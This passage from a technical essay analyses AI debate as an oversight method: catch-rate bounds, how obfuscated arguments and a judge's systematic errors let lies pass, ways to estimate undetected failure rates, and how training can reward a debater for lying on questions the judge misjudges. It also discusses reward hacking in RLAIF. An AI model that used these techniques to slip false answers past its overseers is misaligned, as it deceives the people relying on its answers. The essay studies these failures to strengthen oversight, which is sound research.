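A weight of 1/2 on each of the six subclaims is enough, because any two weights then add up to 1. The total is again 3. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing sensitive sets and hitting them, and notes that their optimal values are always equal.

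The equality makes sense as a game of hide-and-seek. Alice hides her errors in a sensitive set, and Bob looks at one subclaim. If she picks one of the 15 pairs at random, each of the six subclaims is false with probability 1/3, so Bob cannot do better than 1/3 wherever he looks. If he picks one of the six at random, he hits any given pair with probability 1/3, so Alice cannot do better either. The value of the game is 1/ρ, and the dual weights are Bob's best strategy. He divides each weight by the total to get his probabilities:

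*p*(*i*) = *t*(*i*) / (sum of all *t*)

He never looks at the three subclaims that Alice called false, because their weight is 0. Alice needs as many true subclaims as possible, so she gains nothing by wrongly calling one false.

The weights can also be uneven. Suppose a conclusion requires one key study and at least three of five supporting studies to be sound, and Alice says that all six are. The key study alone is a sensitive set, and so is any group of three supporting studies. The best weights are 1 for the key study and 1/3 for each of the others, a total of 8/3. Bob then picks the key study with probability 3/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8, so he has a 3/8 chance of picking an unsound study whether the key study or three supporting studies are unsound. If he picked all six equally often, his chance would fall to 1/6 when only the key study was unsound.

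Allowing uneven weights is an advantage over the robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use for questioning a single system. Their condition counts all answers equally, so under it one key study would make this argument fragile.

*Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) uses such weights for a checker who can examine several answers at once and includes each with probability equal to its weight. In the majority example, this checker would examine three of the six subclaims on average and miss both false ones a quarter of the time. A debate follows only one path, so Bob uses the weights to pick one subclaim at random.

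Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote because the six subclaims are interchangeable, but it may be hard for an irregular rule. The dual has one constraint for every sensitive set. Nine subclaims have at most 511 sensitive sets, but 99 subclaims could have about 10²⁹.

### Why Alice cannot hide the error

The proof that Bob's draw works is short. Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and has passed both checks. Consider all the subclaims she has answered wrongly, though nobody has to know which these are.

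Reversing her answers on exactly this set would make all her answers correct, and so lead to the correct conclusion, which is the opposite of hers. The set is therefore sensitive, so its dual weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws a subclaim from the set with probability at least 1/ρ.

If he draws one, Alice starts the next round with another wrong answer to defend, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the chance that she has either lost already or reached a leaf with a wrong answer is at least

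(1/ρ)^*d* = ρ^(−*d*)

At the leaf, the judge contradicts her and she loses.

This holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power and knows exactly where her errors are, because she commits to her answers before Bob draws his sample. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Alice can gain an advantage if she knows where the flaw is and Bob does not.

An honest Alice wins every debate if she can split each claim within the sensitivity limit and answer every subclaim correctly. Li and colleagues' completeness guarantee therefore has a failure rate of zero, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer.

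### How many debates it takes

If six of the nine subclaims at each split are true and there are three levels of splitting, the catch rate is at least 1/27. The chance that *m* debates all miss a lie is at most (26/27)^*m*, which falls to 1% after about 122 debates. Each debate needs one ruling by the judge.

The bound is exact in this case. Alice's best lie makes two of the six subclaims false at every split, so eight of the 216 leaves Bob can reach are false.

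| Rule at every split, and Alice's answers | Sensitivity | Minimum catch rate over three levels | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine, five true | 5 | 0.8% | About 573 |
| Majority of nine, six true | 3 | 3.7% | About 122 |
| Majority of nine, seven true | 2.33 | 7.9% | About 56 |
| Majority of nine, all true | 1.8 | 17% | About 24 |
| All nine must hold, all true | 9 | 0.14% | About 3,350 |
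| All nine must hold, one false | 1 | 100% | 1 |

When all nine subclaims must hold, each is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1. The catch rate is then 1/729, and 99% confidence takes about 3,350 debates. Checking all 729 leaves would take less work and give certainty. The debates take longer because Bob draws leaves at random and often repeats ones the judge has already checked.

A warning is much easier to check, as the last row shows. Suppose Alice says that a program is unsafe because one named part has a flaw, and then names the faulty piece within that part. Her conclusion rests on a single answer at each level, so Bob always picks that answer, and one debate exposes her if the program is safe.

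If Alice goes 122 debates without losing, a judge who started with a probability of 0.5 that her answer is right can raise it to about 0.99. A judge who started at 0.2 can raise it only to about 0.96, and would need about 159 debates to reach 0.99. Alice may build a new argument each time, because the bound applies to each debate separately.

The saving is much greater for large trees. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. A tree with five such levels has about 9.5 billion leaves, but about 4,060 debates are enough for 99% confidence. The bound on Bob's size in prover-estimator debate was useless for an argument this wide.

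A low sensitivity at each split is not enough if the debate has too many levels. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and keeps halving the range in which a factor could lie. Both halves must be free of factors, so the sensitivity is only 2, and she stays within a limit of 3. But she needs about 2,048 halvings to reach single numbers, so the guaranteed catch rate is 1 in 2²⁰⁴⁸. Bob will almost certainly miss the false leaf, as he did under the older rules, but the judge can now calculate beforehand that winning such a debate proves nothing.

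A single fragile level is manageable. If all nine subclaims must hold at the top but Alice has six-to-three majorities at the two levels below, the proof gives a catch rate of at least 1/9 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/81, so about 371 debates are enough. It would be better to set a limit for each level, because a single limit for the whole tree would have to allow a sensitivity of 9 everywhere.

### Why a cleverer rule would not help much

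Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it.

The proof compares two situations. In one, the judge would confirm every leaf and Alice's conclusion is right. In the other, the judge would answer differently on a set of leaves just large enough to make her conclusion wrong. Suppose a checker may ask about *m* leaves, in any order and with any strategy. Because errors can be spread thinly at every level, there is always such a set for which the probability that the checker asks about any leaf in it is at most *m*/ρ^*d*. If the checker asks about none of them, it cannot tell the two situations apart.

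A checker who wants to be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both situations therefore needs

*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d*

For 99% reliability, this is 27 leaves in the majority example, compared with the protocol's 122. When all the leaves must hold, it is 715 of the 729, so nearly every leaf has to be checked.

The theorem requires every leaf to be a different question. If all 729 leaves asked the same thing, one answer would settle them all.

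The lower bound also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, but a capable Bob may be able to predict what people would say without asking them. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge needs to read only about 13 bits to check a computation of 729 steps, but Bob is all-powerful and the work he does to find the faulty step isn't counted. A real Bob could predict the judge's answer for every leaf of a small tree and point to the one that matters. The lower bound therefore matters most for trees too large for Bob to work through.

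The restriction to asking questions is also essential. Chen and colleagues show that a judge may need only one answer if all possible answers lie on a polynomial of low degree, because errors are then easy to find. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so someone who substitutes one line for another gives wrong values almost everywhere, and a random check will probably reveal the substitution. Any fixed database can be represented by such a polynomial.

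Li and colleagues think it implausible that human judgement could, because a person would essentially have to read the code that implements it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help, or whether Bob could exploit the fact that Alice's computing power is limited too.

### When one loss is too harsh

Li and colleagues define the right answer to a leaf as the answer the judge gives, so the judge in their model is never wrong. Real judges make mistakes, and repeating the debate gives them more chances to make one.

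Suppose the judge rules wrongly on a random 1% of leaves. An honest Alice then wins one debate with probability 0.99, but wins all 122 debates with probability 0.99¹²², or about 0.29. If a single loss means she fails, the repetition that makes the protocol sound also reduces its completeness from 99% to about 29%.

One remedy is to compare loss rates instead of judging Alice dishonest after a single loss. An honest Alice loses 1% of her debates. A dishonest Alice who spreads her errors as thinly as possible loses about 4.6%, because the judge catches her in nearly 1 debate in 27 and also rules against her by mistake in some of the others. If Alice is judged dishonest when she loses ten or more of 400 debates, an honest Alice is wrongly condemned about 1% of the time, and a dishonest Alice escapes about 1% of the time.

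This works only if the judge's error rate is known. If it were 3% instead of 1%, an honest Alice would lose about 12 of the 400 debates on average and would fail about 76% of the time. Comparing loss rates also takes many more debates when the catch rate is far below the judge's error rate. For the tree of 99 papers with five levels, a 1% error rate raises the number of debates from about 4,060 to roughly 180,000.

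Asking again about the leaves on which Alice loses takes much less work. Chen and colleagues suggest making judgements more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people. Suppose a loss counts only if two more judges, whose errors are independent, also rule against Alice.

| Rule, with each judge wrong on a random 1% of leaves | Honest Alice fails | Dishonest Alice passes |
|---|---|---|
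| One loss in 122 debates | 71% | 0.3% |
| Ten losses in 400 debates | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| One confirmed loss in 122 debates | 0.01% | 1.2% |

An honest Alice loses only about one debate in 122 by mistake, so confirming her losses takes two or three extra rulings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same principle in doubly-efficient debate, where the judge polls many raters, but only about the one disputed step.

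Neither remedy works for errors that stay the same from one debate to the next. Suppose Bob can reach 216 leaves, as in the majority example, and the judge always wrongly rejects one of them. An honest Alice has about a 43% chance of reaching that leaf at least once in 122 debates and about a 99% chance in 1,000. Other judges who share the mistake will confirm her loss.

A dishonest Bob can steer every debate to that leaf, because nothing forces him to draw at random. The judge could prevent this by making the random draw instead, but then an honest Bob who knew where a flaw was could not go straight to it.

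Persistent errors can also keep a lie from being exposed. Alice needs only eight false leaves among the 216, and if the judge always accepts those eight, she never loses. The judge's errors would rarely match her false leaves by chance alone, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. UK AISI therefore treats noise and systematic error separately. More sampling can overcome noise, but the procedure that consults the judge must also be robust to systematic error.

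Alice's own mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose she says that six of nine subclaims are true, but one of those six is false. Her conclusion is still right, because five are enough, but if Bob picks the false one, she has to defend a wrong answer and may lose. She loses this way in at least 1 debate in 54, so even with a faultless judge she has about a 90% chance of losing at least once in 122 debates.

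Comparing loss rates would not reliably separate her from a liar. She may lose from 1 in 54 to 1 in 6 of her debates, depending on how many of the smaller claims below the false one are wrong, and the most careful liar loses 1 in 27. Her best defence is to call a subclaim false whenever she doubts it. Under a majority rule, Bob will never examine a subclaim she has called false, and this does not hurt her as long as enough other subclaims remain to keep her conclusion within the sensitivity limit.

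### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

Both protocols measure sensitivity the same way and let Alice use an argument only if errors in its parts have a limited effect on the whole. They differ in what Bob has to do and in what the guarantee covers.

| | Prover-estimator debate | The protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's answers | She answers the main question and says whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low | She answers every subclaim she proposes |
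| Bob's task | Give a probability for every combination of answers | Solve a linear program and draw one subclaim |
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| If Alice's answer is false | Her average payoff over many questions falls | She loses each debate with probability at least ρ^(−*d*) |
| If her answer is true and her argument stable | She earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average | She wins every debate |
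| If her argument is too fragile | She may earn almost nothing | She loses at once |
| Adapting to the opponent | Bob has to adapt to Alice | Neither debater has to adapt |
| Training experiments | Guan and Hou trained small models, which learned little | Li and colleagues report none |

Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger in nearly every row and does not depend on which questions people ask, but it requires Alice to commit to an answer for each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate also requires an honest Alice to know these answers, so the commitment excludes no true claim that their completeness theorem covers.

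Neither protocol can help with a true claim, such as that a large program has no exploitable flaws, if every argument for it is long and needs every step. Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that changing the protocols' rules would not remove this limit, at least while the checkers can only ask people for judgements one at a time.

Both also exclude claims that Alice can support only with subclaims she cannot answer. For example, she may know a claim is true only from long experience. In Li and colleagues' protocol she would have to guess the answers to the subclaims, and a wrong guess can lose her the debate even though her claim is true.

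## Estimating how often debate fails when failures are hard to see

The theorems limit how often debate can fail only when their conditions hold, and nobody can prove that a trained Alice builds stable arguments or that a judge is right about every leaf. Anyone who wants to rely on debate therefore also has to measure its failure rate. Reviewing the verdicts of many debates and counting the wrong ones can underestimate that rate, because a debate won by an obfuscated argument ends like one about a true claim, with no flaw exposed. A reviewer who cannot tell the two apart, as Barnes and Christiano sometimes could not, will miss these failures.

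Failures that reviewers miss distort comparisons as well as totals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, 40 because of ordinary mistakes and 10 because of obfuscated arguments. A reviewer who catches 90% of the ordinary mistakes and none of the obfuscated arguments reports 36 failures. After more training, 40 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, 10 because of ordinary mistakes and 30 because of obfuscated arguments, and the same reviewer reports 9 failures. The reported failure rate has fallen by three quarters, from 3.6% to 0.9%, while the true rate has fallen by only a fifth, from 5% to 4%.

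### Clean results and the detection rate

How much we undercount debate's failures depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that a check after the debate reveals a wrong verdict. This rate is 100% on questions with known answers, because the experimenter can compare the verdict with the answer. If debate failed on 1% of these questions, the probability that 300 debates would all reach the right verdict would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So if all 300 verdicts are right, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the failure rate on these questions is at most 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 debates, all with the right verdict.

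If the check detects only 20% of failures, 300 clean results put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of detectable failures, and so a bound of 5% on the overall failure rate. In general, the bound from 300 clean results is 1% divided by the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Limit on the failure rate after 300 clean results |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 3.7% | 27% |
| 0.98% (ten random checks among 1,024 leaves, one of them false) | None |
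| Unknown | None |

An unknown detection rate gives no limit because a check that never detects anything would also produce 300 clean results.

The detection rate is usually an estimate too. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 of 100 test errors. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 13.7%, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 5% to about 7.3%. Each estimate can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined limit holds with only 90% confidence.

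The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a minimum detection rate even when no correct answers are known in advance. With three levels of six-to-three majorities, each debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/27. If Alice survives one debate on each of 300 questions, her error rate is at most about 27%. With 122 debates on each question, the limit is about 1%, provided that the judge is right about the leaves and Alice's arguments stay within the sensitivity limit.

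To estimate how often debate fails, researchers have to use questions with known answers for most protocols. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training on mathematics problems whose final answers are easy to verify. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged between them. The researchers could see when a model was exploiting errors in its judge because its reward and its true accuracy diverged. Training with debate reduced this exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Exploitation began sooner with a weaker judge, but an extra round of debate could compensate.

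Tests on questions whose answers people can verify can miss obfuscation, because the honest debater can often point to whatever verifies the answer. Debate matters most on questions where the honest debater can't do this, so a failure rate measured on verifiable questions may be too low for those questions.

The design of an experiment can also exclude some failures. Many experiments assign one debater the right answer, so the judge never faces two wrong ones. Elasky and Nakasako found that when both debaters are wrong, judges tend to endorse whatever sounds plausible, and that reading the debate strengthens this tendency.

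A possible compromise is to use hard questions whose answers came out later. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors later corrected a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition, and tested whether automatic verifiers could find the errors. Even after eight attempts, the verifiers missed roughly 40% of the errors the authors reported.

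A detection rate of 60% would raise the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean results only from 1% to 1.7%. But that detection rate applies to errors that the authors eventually noticed, and the verifiers probably do worse on errors that nobody has noticed. False alarms are also hard to count, because a verifier may report a real error that the authors missed.

### Flaws planted on purpose

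An experimenter who plants a flaw knows it is there and can count how often a debate or a reviewer finds it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors meant to lower the grade by a chosen number of points. This produced 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions with known grades. They note that this method gives more control over the type and severity of errors than collecting mistakes that language models make on their own.

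Experts can disagree about how serious a planted error is. Two experts who graded these solutions from 0 to 7 gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

If a proof is written in Lean, a computer can at least confirm that a planted error is an error. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) kept only altered proofs that Lean could parse but rejected, and discarded superficial mistakes. It used a general-purpose language model to generate the errors, to avoid reproducing the typical failures of one specialised theorem prover. Planted errors can always follow a pattern typical of the person or model that made them, though, and a reviewer who learns to recognise that pattern will appear more reliable than they are.

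The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) planted 95 errors in proofs from 15 subjects and compared two ways of checking the proofs with language models. In the first, a model rewrites the proof as a series of small changes, each with a justification, and other models check whether each justification covers the whole change. An assumption that the proof never mentions shows up as a change without a justification. In the second, a model judges the proof as a whole.

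| Planted errors | Found by checking each change | Found by judging the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premises | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Fabricated citations | 100% | 90% |
| All 95 errors | 94.7% | 83.2% |

The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Someone who used the overall rate of 83.2% for judging whole proofs would conclude from 300 clean results that at most 1.2% of proofs are flawed. If all the real flaws were hidden premises, the correct limit would be 1.6%.

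That correction is small, but the length of the argument can matter more. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports a test in which researchers changed one detail in real proofs, for example "irrational" to "rational". Models became much worse at detecting the change as the proofs grew longer. The researchers warn that the data are noisy, but a detection rate measured on short proofs is a poor guide to arguments with a thousand steps.

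Saldivar and Slivinski also divide the probability of missing an error into the probability that the error never becomes visible to the judge and the probability that it does but the judge overlooks it. In a debate, the first happens when the path ends at a true leaf, and the second when it ends at a false leaf that the judge accepts. An experimenter can measure the two separately by planting flaws, then sending some judges straight to the false leaf and letting other debates run without intervention.

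Improving the judge helps little when Bob cannot find the flaw. If one leaf in 1,024 is false and the debate follows a random path, a judge who wrongly accepts a tenth of false leaves catches the flaw in about 0.09% of debates, and a perfect judge catches it in only 0.10%. If Bob can find the flaw, he leads every debate to it, so the catch rate depends only on the judge's error rate.

A careful reader could in principle find all of these planted errors. Testing a check on them measures how well it handles errors of that kind, but its detection rate for obfuscated arguments remains unknown.

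### Two checkers and the errors they share

A method called capture-recapture can estimate the number of wrong verdicts without known answers or planted flaws. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two reviewers check the same verdicts independently. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the 15 on the second list imply a total of 30. In general, the estimate is

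(errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

Together the reviewers have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently. But some errors are harder than others for everyone to find, so the reviewers' lists overlap more than the calculation assumes, and the estimate is too low.

| Errors that exist | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Estimate | True total |
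|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 equally difficult | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| The same 30, plus 60 that neither can find | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 40 that each finds 90% of the time, 60 that each finds 10% of the time | 42 | 42 | 33 | 53 | 100 |

The first two rows contain identical data. Obfuscated arguments are the 60 errors in the second row, so no analysis of the reviewers' lists can reveal them.

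The planted errors in *Theoria* allow a test of the estimation method, because the true total is known. Checking each change found 90 errors, judging whole proofs found 79, and 78 were on both lists. Together, the two checks found 91 different errors and missed four. The estimated total is 90 × 79 / 78, or about 91, which wrongly suggests that they missed almost none. If the two checks had missed errors independently, both would have missed only about one.

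More varied reviewers would help with the third row of the table. On 185 expert-level questions, Saldivar and Slivinski found that the two methods mostly failed on different questions. Both methods failed on between 14% and 36% of the questions that at least one got wrong. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models used as judges can share nearly all their mistakes, and two such judges are of little use here. Reviewers with different training, tools and access to the evidence would be better, but they still cannot count a flaw that none of them can find.

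False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If each reviewer in the first example also lists five correct verdicts as errors, and none of these is on both lists, the estimate rises from 30 to 25 × 20 / 10, or 50. Someone therefore has to confirm every reported error before using the formula. This is easy when a reviewer can show exactly where an argument goes wrong, and much harder when the reviewer only suspects that it does.

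### What Alice's payoffs reveal

Prover-estimator debate offers a way to estimate accuracy that does not require anyone to find an error. The soundness part of Theorem 6.1 limits Alice's average payoff against a suitable Bob, with a small allowance η for errors in his probabilities. Rearranging that limit gives

share answered correctly ≥ ρ^(*d*+1) × (average payoff − η)

With ρ and *d* both at 3, an Alice who always answers honestly and has stable arguments earns at least 1/81. Suppose she earns 0.95/81 on average and η is 0.01/81. She must then be right on at least 94% of questions, so the failure rate is at most 6%. The experimenter needs only her payoffs to calculate this bound, and the protocol already produces them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that Alice's expected payoff shows whether training has succeeded.

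A low payoff is harder to interpret, because Alice may be giving wrong answers or defending right answers with fragile arguments. In the example where all nine subclaims must hold at every split, an Alice who is always right gets a payoff of 1/729. The formula then shows only that she is right on at least 10% of questions.

A high payoff is reliable evidence of Alice's accuracy only if Bob is strong enough. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists for each Alice, but the payoffs come from debates with the Bob that training produced. If he is weaker than the Bob in the theorem, Alice gets a higher payoff and appears more accurate than she is.

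Very small errors by Bob can make Alice seem much more accurate than she is. Suppose Alice is right on 65% of questions and would earn an average of 0.65/81 per debate against a strong Bob. The actual Bob's probabilities for the leaves are off by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and Alice can tell in which direction. Because payoffs at the leaves have a weight of 1, this gains her another 0.0037, or 0.30/81, per debate. Her average payoff rises to 0.95/81, so she appears to be right on 95% of questions before the allowance for η.

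A hopeless Bob is easier to notice. Suppose he gives every leaf a probability of 0.5, much like the guesses in the sample debate that Guan and Hou published, and Alice has hidden a single flaw among 729 leaves. She can pick almost any leaf, call his probability too low and gain about 0.5. That is 40 times the most she could gain honestly against a good Bob, and it would imply that she was right on about 4,000% of questions, which is impossible. An average gain clearly above 1/81 + η therefore shows that Bob is too weak, though a lower average does not show that he is strong enough.

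One way to test whether Bob is strong enough is to stop training Alice, keep training Bob, and see whether her average payoff falls. If it does, he was too weak. If it doesn't, he may be strong enough, or his training may have stalled, as training did for Guan and Hou. The judge's errors also cause undeserved payoffs, which more training for Bob may not remove.

Even with an ideal Bob, the payoffs are expensive to measure because they vary so much more than they average. If they have a standard deviation of 1, estimating an average of 1/81 to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes

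(1.96 × 1 / (0.1 × 1/81))² ≈ 2.5 million debates

An error of 10% of the payoff corresponds to an error of about ten percentage points in accuracy. About 96 questions with known answers are enough to estimate accuracy to within that margin. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 250 million debates.

| ρ | Levels of splitting | Honest payoff | Debates needed to measure it to within 10% |
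|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/27 | 280,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/81 | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 4 | 1/243 | 23 million |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 25 million |

A standard deviation of 1 is a cautious assumption, and halving it would cut each number to a quarter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that about ρ^*d* debates are enough to provide a useful training signal, which is 27 in the three-level example. Measuring an average against this much noise takes far more debates, because the number needed grows with the square of 1/payoff.

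### Experiments with arguments nobody can refute

Ordinary errors also hide obfuscation in experiments with known answers. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes responded to Irving's complaint about underpowered experiments by saying that she favoured well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to ask whether debate gets the right answer "with very high reliability", rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Testing for a significant margin needs a large sample, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said that this high standard distinguished her experiments from some later ones.

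The effect of obfuscation is easier to detect when judges make few other errors. Suppose obfuscation adds five percentage points to the error rate. If judges are otherwise wrong 40% of the time, an experimenter needs about 1,500 debates with obfuscation and 1,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If judges are otherwise wrong only 1% of the time, about 200 of each are enough.

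Published trials are often closer to the first case. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate significantly improved people's accuracy, but about 42% of their verdicts were still wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski's system did much better. Of the 105 answers it certified on expert-level questions, 91.4% were right, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate among certified answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

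UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use an obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou had no such dataset. They also kept their debates shallow to save computation, which ruled out the long chains of dependent subclaims where obfuscation arises. They recommend testing for obfuscation only after the judge's rulings are consistent, Alice's subclaims make sense and Bob's probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise an experimenter could not tell a hidden flaw from ordinary incompetence.

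A dataset of this kind needs flaws that the experimenter can find and the debaters cannot. Factoring is an easy source of such flaws, because an experimenter who multiplies two large primes knows the factors. But a judge could learn to distrust factoring arguments by their form, so success on them would show little about how well debate works in physics.

Barnes and Christiano's recipe, which argues from an uncertain claim A to a false conclusion F, suggests a harder test. The experimenter could choose as A the result of a study published after the debaters' training ended, provided that both debaters consider it 50% likely and cannot look it up. The experimenter would then know whether A is true, and therefore whether the flaw is in "A" or in "A implies F". For comparison, the test could include honest arguments of the same form, each with a true conclusion and an equally uncertain A that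 turned out to be true. If debate helps the judge distinguish the two kinds of argument, the judge should accept the honest ones more often.

Such a test measures how often a judge accepts an obfuscated argument, but the failure rate also depends on how often these arguments occur. If judges accept 30% of them and they occur in 2% of debates, obfuscation causes wrong verdicts in 0.6% of debates. If training makes them occur in half of all debates, the figure is 15%. To find out how often they occur, researchers would have to reward dishonest debaters for constructing them on ordinary questions and measure the share of questions on which the debaters succeed.

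Trials with human debaters can help estimate how often debate fails, but their results may not carry over to AI systems. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* calls for small trials to improve the design of debate experiments, and for a test of prover-estimator debate with people. It also notes that cross-examination, one remedy for ambiguous arguments, relies on saved copies of a debater's earlier state. People can't be copied this way, so human trials may show more failures from ambiguity than AI debates would.

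Researchers also need to know how often debate rejects true claims because those claims lack a stable argument. Pfau proposed measuring this with "proof advice" questions about whether a proof uses a given theorem, where only the experimenter can look up the answer in the textbook. Pfau chose the task as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. It would show how often honest debaters can make a case based on judgement and taste. But a wrong verdict could come from a weak honest case as easily as from a hidden flaw.

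UK AISI suggests a more direct test of stability, in which experimenters make small changes to a debate's inputs and measure how much the outcome changes. The estimate depends on which changes they make. Suppose a majority vote over nine subclaims, six of them true, decides the conclusion. If an experimenter reverses each answer independently with probability 10%, the conclusion changes in about 8.7% of trials, which suggests a sensitivity of 0.87, but the true value of ρ is 3. The experimenter would find it by reversing a random pair of the six true answers in 30% of trials. Each of the six would still have a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would change whenever a pair was reversed.

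## What debaters learn from undecided and mistaken verdicts

Debate is meant mainly for training models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, explains that after training only Alice's first answer is kept, while Bob, any rebuttals and the judge are discarded. Nobody acts on the verdicts, so a wrong one does harm only through what it teaches Alice. What it teaches her depends on how the judge would have treated a different answer to the same question.

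### The margin for honesty

Suppose Alice receives a reward of 1 if she wins and 0 otherwise. Her margin for honesty on a question is the probability that she wins with an honest answer minus the probability that she wins with a dishonest one.

| What the judge does | Honest answer wins | Dishonest answer wins | Margin | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually recognises the truth | 90% | 10% | +0.8 | Honesty |
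| Stays undecided whatever Alice says | 0% | 0% | 0 | Neither |
| Is misled | 30% | 70% | −0.4 | Lying |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the same quantity, which they call *J*, for a common training method. The method samples several answers to one question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, it changes at the rate

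−η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model starts out lying half of the time, *p* falls at a rate of 0.1η on the first kind of question and rises at 0.05η on the third. On the second kind all the rewards are equal, so the method has nothing to compare and *p* stays where it is.

In this model, only the sign of *J* determines where training ends up. A judge with a margin of +0.1 eventually teaches honesty as completely as one with +0.8, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative. Training can teach honesty only if the debater occasionally gives honest answers at the start, because it cannot reinforce an answer the debater never gives.

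An undecided verdict does not change how honest Alice is on that question, though habits she picks up on other questions can. A judge who accepts every answer also produces a margin of zero, so that judge is as useless a source of reward as one who never decides.

### Why a judge's accuracy is a poor guide

A judge can reward either honesty or lying, regardless of whether most of its verdicts are right.

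| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct verdicts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Slightly prefers wrong answers | 85% | 95% | 69% | −0.10 |
| Rejects nearly everything | 30% | 5% | 43% | +0.25 |

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* avoids this problem by tracking the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which always has the same sign as the difference between the two acceptance rates. The researchers count a decline in the coefficient during training as reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in its judge.

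Even this measure can mislead if it pools different questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and Alice's answers are right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. A judge who can tell how hard a question is, but not whether an answer is right, accepts 90% of all answers to easy questions and 10% of all answers to hard ones. Overall, the judge accepts 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, an apparent margin of +0.64. But the margin on each question is zero, so a training method that compares answers to the same question gives no signal that favours honesty.

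### A good average that rewards some lies

Now suppose the margin is +0.8 on 90% of questions and −0.4 on the other 10%. The average is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = +0.68

With the win rates from the first table, Alice's options are:

| What Alice does | Wins on the 90% | Wins on the 10% | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers honestly | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| Always lies | 10% | 70% | 16% |
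| Lies only on the 10% | 90% | 70% | 88% |

If Alice cannot tell which questions the judge will get wrong, she has to treat all the questions alike. Honesty earns a positive reward on average, so training teaches her to be honest even on the questions the judge gets wrong. If she can identify those questions, training rewards her for lying on them.

Alice doesn't need to identify the misjudged questions perfectly. Suppose a group of questions has some feature in common, such as a long calculation in an unfamiliar branch of physics, and a share *s* of them are misjudged. The average margin in that group is 0.8 − 1.2*s*, which is negative once *s* exceeds two thirds. Alice also doesn't have to reason about the judge, since trial and error in training can strengthen the link between the feature and lying. This is consistent with the theorem on where prover-estimator training should end up, under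 which Alice can be wrong on a small share of questions.

There is some evidence that models learn a judge's weaknesses easily. The DeepMind researchers trained one model to please the judge and another on the correct answers, both using a fifth of their data. What the first model learned carried over better to new questions. They suggest this is because a judge's errors are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that a few questions with exploitable verdicts could therefore have an outsized effect.

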